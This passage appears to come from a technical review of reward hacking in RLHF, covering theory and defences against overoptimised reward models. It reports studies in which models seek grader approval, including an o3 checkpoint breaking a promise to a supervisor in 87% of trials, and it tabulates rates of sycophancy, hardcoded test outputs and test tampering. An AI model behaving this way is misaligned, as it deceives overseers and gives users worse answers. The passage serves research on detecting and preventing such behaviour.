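More comparisons of the same kind would not help much here, because length and quality really are correlated in the data. The reward model has to be trained on pairs in which the longer answer is no more informative, such as an answer and a padded copy of it. Once the policy has started to pad, its own answers will provide such pairs if people compare them.

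Length is the most familiar of these features. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add politeness, formatting and agreement with the user. They argue that policies drift towards such features because producing them is easier than reasoning better. They also describe a related weakness, in which a reward model gives the same score to two answers that differ in an important way, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication. Training then does not favour the proof, and the policy may settle on whichever is easier to produce.

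### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) shows how accurate a reward model must be to rule out this problem altogether. It calls a proxy hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper proves that when the available policies include every small variation on some policy (mathematically, when they contain an open set), the proxy is hackable unless it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the two expected rewards is the same for every available policy.

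Ranking all the *answers* correctly is not enough. Suppose one prompt has three possible answers, which the reward model puts in the right order:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | 2 | 2 |

A policy that gives the good answer 55 per cent of the time and the bad one 45 per cent earns 1.1 in both proxy and true reward. A policy that always gives the fair answer earns a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the mixed policy to the fair one therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, even though the reward model ranks all three answers correctly.

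A policy's expected reward, whether proxy or true, is the average of its answers' rewards weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. Unless the two expected rewards always rise together, some small shift in the probabilities raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and a policy free to move in every direction can make that shift. To prevent this, the proxy must equal the true reward times a positive constant that is the same for all prompts, plus a number that may differ from prompt to prompt. If the multiplier varied, the policy could gain proxy reward on a prompt where the reward model exaggerates differences while losing more true reward on another. No reward model trained on a finite set of human comparisons will meet that standard.

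The theorem shows only that a bad switch exists somewhere among the available policies, and a real training run may never make it. In the example, continuing to maximise the proxy leads to a policy that gives the good answer every time, which also maximises true reward. The condition is also much weaker for a short list of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, which an imperfect proxy may well rank correctly. Developers therefore cannot certify a reward model as safe to optimise by testing it alone, and have to include the policies that training produces in the test.

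### Policies that aim at the grader's approval

A policy can pad its answers without representing a reward model, because training made padding more probable. Adversarial Goodhart, however, requires the policy to actively manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues excluded it from their 2022 analysis because their models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for stronger models.

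Researchers have since begun to measure something close to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader here is any process that scores the model's outputs, including a reward model. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader:

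1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. They finetuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

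The documents must describe a second authority's preference because, when they described only one, models tended to infer that the other authorities wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think the test rewards.

To test the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. For the version trained to please graders, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed its use of one style by 81 percentage points on short Python tasks. The method worked less well on the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

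The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

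Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this task the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

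| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly as often before it had seen any of the documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that they taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. This is still troubling because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

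Training that encourages cheating on tests had a similar effect. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its graders, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, against 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figures were 15 and 2. But the increase over ordinary training may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

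None of this is direct evidence about learned reward models. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, and the experiments measured whose preference a model followed, not whether a reward model's score rose as the answers got worse. The closest evidence is an experiment, cited by Højmark and colleagues, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) used similar documents to teach models what reward models prefer. The models then behaved in line with those preferences, so a model can act on beliefs about a reward model once it has them. It is still unknown whether ordinary RLHF produces such beliefs and the disposition to act on them.

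A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour changes with its belief about the grader when the task stays the same. Testing for this takes a lot of work because each comparison needs two finetuned copies of the model and about 20 million tokens of documents per copy. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a grader is easier but misses cases. On tasks designed to bring the behaviour out, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent.

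Reward-seeking also weakens the remedies for the other mechanisms. If a policy has merely learned to pad its answers, correcting the reward model's bias toward length should train the padding away. A reward-seeking policy would stop padding too, but only because it would adjust to the corrected score, and it would then earn full reward. The correction would improve its answers without removing the reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the training data in general has the same limitation, because training has nothing to penalise if a policy correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

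### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

The variety of the training may affect whether this disposition spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

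Training across many environments can favour reward-seeking over habits that work in only one. Suppose a run reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times. With one environment, a habit that works only there can receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If the run is spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit receives about 10, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still receive all 1,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the same reason for expecting a single goal that applies in every context to prevail. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough.

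However, sound reasoning and arithmetic also carry over between environments, so varied training should strengthen them too. The prediction is also hard to apply to RLHF, where the prompts vary but a single reward model often scores all the answers. If that reward model scores long answers higher, padding raises the reward on every prompt, and a policy can learn to pad as a habit without representing the grader. Reward-seeking would have a clearer advantage where the scoring standard varies, either because different graders score different tasks or because the reward model changes during the run.

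## Training against a frozen reward model

Freezing the reward model keeps the scoring standard the same for the whole run, so a rise in the average score cannot come from a more lenient reward model, and developers can reproduce a suspicious score later. A fixed standard also suits PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with an estimate of what the policy usually earns on such prompts. That estimate goes out of date whenever the reward model changes.

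A policy cannot alter a frozen reward model, so it can increase its reward only by producing answers that the model already scores highly. In co-training, the policy's answers influence how the reward model will score later ones, and a reward-seeking policy might learn to use that influence.

A frozen reward model's mistakes go uncorrected throughout the run. If it overvalues warnings to check recent sources, it gives the thousandth unnecessary warning the same bonus as the first. Such mistakes can ruin a run. Hong and colleagues trained a policy against a frozen reward model and saw its accuracy on mathematics problems collapse. Developers can make the reward model harder to exploit before the run begins, limit how far the policy moves during the run, or do both.

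### Penalties, limits and early stopping

The simplest way to limit the policy is early stopping, in which the developer saves checkpoints, measures their quality independently and keeps the best one. A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ applies during training, and the policy settles where any further gain in reward would be outweighed by the added penalty. In constrained optimisation, the developer maximises proxy reward subject to a maximum KL divergence $K$. Training software can approximate this by raising $\beta$ when the divergence is above a target and lowering it when it is below, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In theory, the best policy under a limit $K$ is also the best policy under some fixed $\beta$, so the two methods differ mainly in whether the developer chooses $K$ or $\beta$.

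Gao and colleagues compared several KL penalties using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run level off sooner, so they likened it to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

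Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, report results that seem to contradict this finding, but the policies they compared ended at very different KL divergences. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model, acting as judge, preferred the policy's summaries to human ones 40.2 per cent of the time when training included a KL penalty, but only 7.2 per cent of the time when it did not. The penalised policy ended at a KL divergence of 9 nats and the other at 193. The results therefore show that the policy needed some limit, but not that a penalty works better than stopping an unpenalised run at 9 nats, which is the comparison that Gao and colleagues made.

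A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also reduce quality, because it discourages useful changes to the policy as well as harmful ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a single reward model trained on comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong. Overoptimisation disappeared only when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ reached 0.2, and at that setting the final gold reward was significantly lower.

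Early stopping lets a developer with a good independent measure of quality choose among many checkpoints from one run, while trying another value of $\beta$ takes another run. With a penalty, the exact stopping point matters less, because the policy changes little between checkpoints once it has converged. Without an independent measure, the developer has no sound way to choose either the stopping point or $\beta$.

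### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits how often a policy can give unusual answers, but not how much reward it gets from each one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this matters by writing the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and examining how the error is distributed over the reference policy's answers. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$; a normal distribution is light-tailed.

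Take a policy that copies the reference policy except that, with probability $a = 5/t$, it gives an answer whose error exceeds $t$. These rare answers raise the average proxy reward by at least 5 points, because $(5/t) \times t = 5$. If the reference policy gives such answers with probability $q$, the cost is

$$\text{KL} = a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

The result depends on how fast $q$ falls as $t$ grows:

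| Threshold $t$ | Share of exploiting answers | KL if $q = t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

With the light tail, the 5-point gain always requires a divergence of about 5 nats. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, even for a gain of 500 points. Since the policy otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its true quality is hardly any better. A stronger penalty does not exclude such policies, because any multiple of a divergence that approaches zero also approaches zero.

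Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit. This extends the result for Gaussian noise in the previous section. With heavy-tailed noise, even without a KL penalty, average true quality rises at first as a developer selects answers with higher and higher scores, then returns to the reference policy's average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors. Noise alone can therefore make gold reward rise and then fall, although not below its starting level.

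The reward models the researchers tested did not appear to produce heavy-tailed scores. The researchers scored 16,000 short answers from a Llama chat model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous for Starling. Because sampling rarely reaches the tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured the whole score, not the error alone, and in real reward models the error probably depends on the quality of the answer. Even so, the results indicate that this failure is unlikely in the models tested.

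Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may never find the low-divergence policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once the average reward is high, the policy in such a run can gain by making its rare exploits more extreme and offset the extra divergence by letting its ordinary answers get worse. They base this judgment on a toy model and have not proved it. Capping the reward for each answer would remove the problem, but applying a function that levels off the *average* reward would make it worse, because training would then favor bringing the divergence back to zero.

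### Penalising rare answers more heavily

KL divergence is lenient towards rare exploits because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an answer a million times as probable multiplies the ratio by a million but adds only 13.8 to its logarithm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

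For the heavy-tailed policy with $t = 1{,}000$ in the table above, the KL divergence is 0.07 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 25,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues set a realistic standard for a reward model, requiring only that its scores have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They say a policy has hacked the reward if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the reference policy. Their standard is much weaker than the exact match in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, but it is still enough to prove a lower bound on the policy's true improvement.

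The idea behind the bound is easiest to see for a single prompt. Rescale the proxy reward $P$ and the true reward $T$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's answers. Then $P = rT + E$, where the remainder $E$ is uncorrelated with $T$ and has variance $1 - r^2$. When the policy changes, the average of $E$ can move by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). Removing the largest possible contribution of $E$ from the proxy gain leaves

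$$\text{gain in } T \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in } P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the correlation $r$ is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8$, or 0.38. For best-of-$n$ sampling with normally distributed scores and the same correlation, the guaranteed true gain falls from 0.44 at $n = 4$ to 0.19 at $n = 16$, and no gain is guaranteed at $n = 32$, even though the proxy gain keeps growing. Developers would also need reliable labels to estimate $r$.

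The researchers tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. They compared the situations that each policy reached as well as its actions, because a small change in steering can put a car in a very different place. For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent if the whole answer counts as a single action. In all four settings, this approach gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on actions. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version, and often did better. The chi-squared penalty's advantage may not carry over to every method. In Xu and colleagues' summarisation test, a method that trains the policy directly on human comparisons with a chi-squared penalty won 39.2 per cent of the time against human summaries, no better than PPO with a KL penalty.

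### How far the comparisons can support the policy

The right limit on the policy also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues derive a bound that contains both the limit and the amount of data. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's average gain in true reward over the reference policy.

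The KL divergence limits the gain first. A standard inequality relates the average of any quantity under the new policy to the KL divergence and the quantity's distribution under the old one. For normally distributed rewards and any $s > 0$, it gives

$$\Delta \leq \frac{K}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data impose a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit any one prompt. The developer has learned nothing about the others, so their expected reward is just $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than to choose the best of the roughly $2pM$ answers that appeared in the data. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. With a small allowance for prompts that have no such answer, the two limits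 together are

$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that this rate is achievable. If the developer compares every pair within a fixed set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, they learn the ranking of those answers, and for large $M$ the resulting gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 13.3 nats if every answer suits every prompt and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand does. Raising the KL limit past the data term does not raise the bound further, but this does not imply that true quality will fall.

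To test the formula, they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with $n$ up to 8,192, on 128 prompts outside the training data. They fitted straight lines to these peaks, using ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the fit against $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$.

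These fits do not establish that the square root is right. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when a third of that proxy's labels were wrong. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root had a statistically significant advantage. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The improvement may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons. A more basic mismatch is that, in the theory, comparisons give no information about answers that never appeared in them, whereas a real reward model is useful precisely because it generalises to new answers.

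If the formula holds, adding data is an inefficient way to protect a frozen reward model. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent, and doubling to 600,000 adds less than 3 per cent. The measured gain need not grow by the same percentages, because the fitted lines have an intercept. The suggested KL limits do not transfer to PPO, which uses far more divergence for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so no policy learned to write answers outside that pool.

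### Ensembles

Training several reward models and combining their scores can reduce errors without new labels. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained model but with different random seeds, and combined them in three ways. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.9, and all give another answer 2.4:

| Combined score | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
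|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The answer whose score the reward models disagree on still has the higher mean score, because one model greatly overrates it. The answer whose score they agree on ranks higher when answers are compared by their lowest score or with a variance penalty.

The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version, the researchers added noise by reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers by the ensemble's lowest score or with the variance penalty caused no overoptimisation, but choosing by the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average for a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent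 with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01. This penalty was a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and it caused no notable loss of gold reward.

Penalising disagreement within an ensemble does not correct mistakes that all its members share, such as a bias towards length. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including work by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. In the paper's own measurements, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers written to exploit one of the models. Disagreement therefore helps to detect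 very unusual answers, but penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise to the scores of ordinary ones.

### Pessimistic reward models

Xu and colleagues make a single reward model cautious by lowering its scores where the human comparisons do not support them. Starting from an ordinary reward model, they repeat two steps before policy training begins:

1. For each prompt, sample 64 answers from the starting policy and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
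2. Update the reward model to lower the scores of these selected answers relative to the reference policy's answers, while still predicting the human comparisons accurately.

The human comparisons limit which answers the reward model can mark down. If people clearly preferred a certain kind of answer, the model cannot mark it down without predicting their choices less accurately. It can still mark down an answer that scored highly only because of poor extrapolation. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as with any other reward model, provided that the comparisons adequately cover the better policy's answers and the model can represent the true reward.

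In their summarisation experiment, they trained policies with PPO against the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The win rates are against human summaries:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 12 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114 |

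The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse. The policy moved 114 nats from its starting point and still wrote good summaries, so a large KL divergence is not in itself evidence of overoptimisation. But the best result was only 0.6 percentage points above that of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and combining pessimism with a KL penalty made the policy worse. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the advantage was larger, at 98.3 against 91.8 per cent positive. That task has a simple, exactly measurable goal, and all the models had about a billion parameters, so these experiments do not show that pessimism works as well for large models with open-ended goals.

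### Training on adversarial answers

A more direct approach is to find bad answers that score well and teach the reward model to reject them before the run. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, generate such answers by misspelling and duplicating words in existing ones, swapping tokens to raise the score, and inserting unrelated sentences. The loss penalises the reward model whenever the corrupted version scores higher than the original. They also train the model to predict preferences correctly despite small changes to each token's numerical representation.

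They then attacked the reward models with up to 512 successive edits, trying to make a rejected answer outscore the chosen one. Combined training reduced the success rate from 93 to 63 per cent for spelling and word-order edits, and from 95 to 65 per cent for token swaps guided by the reward model's own gradients. The success rate fell only from 99 to 97 per cent for swaps that kept the text more natural, although successful attacks needed more edits.

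The hardened reward models also produced slightly better policies. On 1,774 prompts, a language-model judge preferred policies trained against the medium-strength version to those trained against the ordinary one by 46 to 43 per cent with a weak KL penalty, and by 46 to 40 per cent with a penalty twice as strong. The rest were ties. Both differences were statistically significant, and the preferred policies also drifted less from the reference policy. But training does not change a policy's responses in the way an attacker's local edits would, so resistance to such edits only indirectly measures how reliable the reward model will be during training.

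Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy, the attacker, to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. They keep the most extreme cases, pair each with an ordinary answer marked as the better one, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons. Then they retrain the target reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. No person labels these pairs, so the method depends on the second reward model being right.

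The researchers checked 50 attacks on each of three leading reward models, and human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 79 to 100 per cent of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, to answers without punctuation. A policy can exploit these failures without the extreme scores of the heavy-tailed case if, for every prompt, it can write a bad answer that scores moderately well.

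Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their best quality in the gold-model experiment was only slightly higher. The main benefit is therefore more time to stop training safely, which is less useful to a developer who already measures quality well. The method used about three times as much computation (672 GPU-hours instead of 224). Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

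### Adding an auditor

Instead of correcting the reward model, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, freeze it and train a second network to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. This auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. It trains against an attacking policy that tries to score highly without detection. The researchers then freeze the auditor too, and train the real policy on the reward

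$$r(x,y) \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how severely suspicion reduces the score. (This works only if scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by a fraction would raise it.)

The activations contain information that the score leaves out. On 500 good answers and 500 exploits chosen for their high scores, the average rewards were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89, but the auditor gave average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. The study also compares several defences on the same tasks. These are its results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hardcoding test outputs or tampering with tests:

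| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained once on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
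| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced both kinds of exploitation but, as expected of a limit on all change, also lowered helpfulness and the share of tests passed. The ensemble simply averaged its models' scores, the least cautious of the three methods that Coste and colleagues tried, so the table probably understates what ensembles can do. The auditor gave the best results on every measure except helpfulness, where it came within a point of unrestricted PPO. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed the coding tasks almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

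Beigi and colleagues attribute their auditor's advantage over a retrained reward model to continuous monitoring, since a policy can eventually learn to exploit a reward model that is repaired only once. But the auditor is also fixed during policy training, so it isn't updated if the policy finds a new kind of exploit. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or padding could detect the other fairly well, but both did little better than chance on code gaming. Given one genuine answer and one exploit, they rated the genuine one higher less than 60 per cent of the time. The auditor also learns to recognise good answers mainly from those people preferred, so it may miss any fault that the human comparisons already reward.

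## Retraining the reward model in rounds on new human labels

The policy may write answers unlike any that people have compared, however carefully developers prepare the reward model. Retraining in rounds lets people label those answers, but each round requires another labelling campaign.

### Early comparisons of old and fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout the run. They started with clips from a policy that acted at random, then reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to training time, so each doubling of training time added roughly the same number of labels. To test whether the later labels mattered, they also tried collecting all the labels at the start, keeping the total at 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The labels came from the true reward, so they contained no human error.

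The policies trained only on early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A random policy rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned more from the early clips about missing the ball than about scoring. The method normally updates the reward model within a single run, so the result is evidence for collecting fresh labels in general, but not specifically for doing so in separate rounds.

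Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant in separate rounds. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers first checked whether the reward model was calibrated, meaning that people choose the higher-scoring of two replies as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very close to calibrated, but its accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such replies. High-scoring replies are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and there were few of them in the training data.

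The researchers therefore gave their best policy to the crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Over about five weeks of roughly weekly policy updates, they added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several policies at once to keep the new data diverse.

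The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model was correct on 74 per cent of test pairs from the original assistant, 70 per cent of those from best-of-$n$ sampling and 67 per cent of those from the reinforcement-learning policies.

In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the original assistant. They trained another with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the original assistant, best-of-$n$ sampling and the later policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and because both datasets were the same size, the gain did not come from having more data. But the test cannot separate the contribution of the later policies' data from that of the best-of-$n$ data. The crowdworkers may also have improved as the project went on. The retrained reward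 model was still not fully reliable, since its predictions did not match the crowdworkers' ratings of the later policies.

There is similar evidence from mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge solutions to problems with checkable answers. Judges trained on the policy's own solutions produced better policies than judges trained on solutions from elsewhere, and also did better than judges that were only prompted, not trained, including a larger model.

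### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold reward after a single reinforcement-learning run, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, to estimate the benefit of retraining. As before, the distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers $d/k$, and the gains add up to

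$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. With the invented constants used earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and a total distance of 20, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 |
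| 20 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 47.6 |

With these constants, four rounds give more than three times the 3.1 that the best possible single run achieves. The last row, where 2,000 tiny rounds give more than twice as much as 20 short ones, is absurd and results from the formula's infinite slope at zero distance. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail below some minimum distance per round, but they do not know what that minimum is.

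Even for rounds of a sensible length, the estimate is optimistic because it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so every round begins with the same steep improvement. Bai and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest otherwise, since better answers are harder to rank, and a policy that has already improved has less left to gain. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that distances add up from round to round, which requires each round to continue from the previous policy and keep moving it away from the original one.

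The prediction also depends on stopping each round early. With these constants, a run has lost all its gains by the time it reaches a distance of 28, so four rounds that each went that far would produce no improvement.

More rounds do not change the $\alpha$ term. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward as the effect of selecting on noise. If the proxy reward rises by 1.5 for each unit of distance and $\alpha$ is 1, then at the start of every round a third of the apparent gain is noise. Retraining also cannot remove labellers' consistent mistakes, because each new batch of labels contains them again.

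### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy that they had first fine-tuned on example answers. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a second set of experiments. In each of the four rounds, the gold model compared two of the latest policy's answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the proxy and gold models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 prompts that neither the proxy nor the policy had trained on.

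The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by just 0.02. With such a weak penalty, the policy badly overoptimised in the first round, and its gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats.

The researchers varied three choices that the basic procedure leaves open:

| Choice | Options | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|
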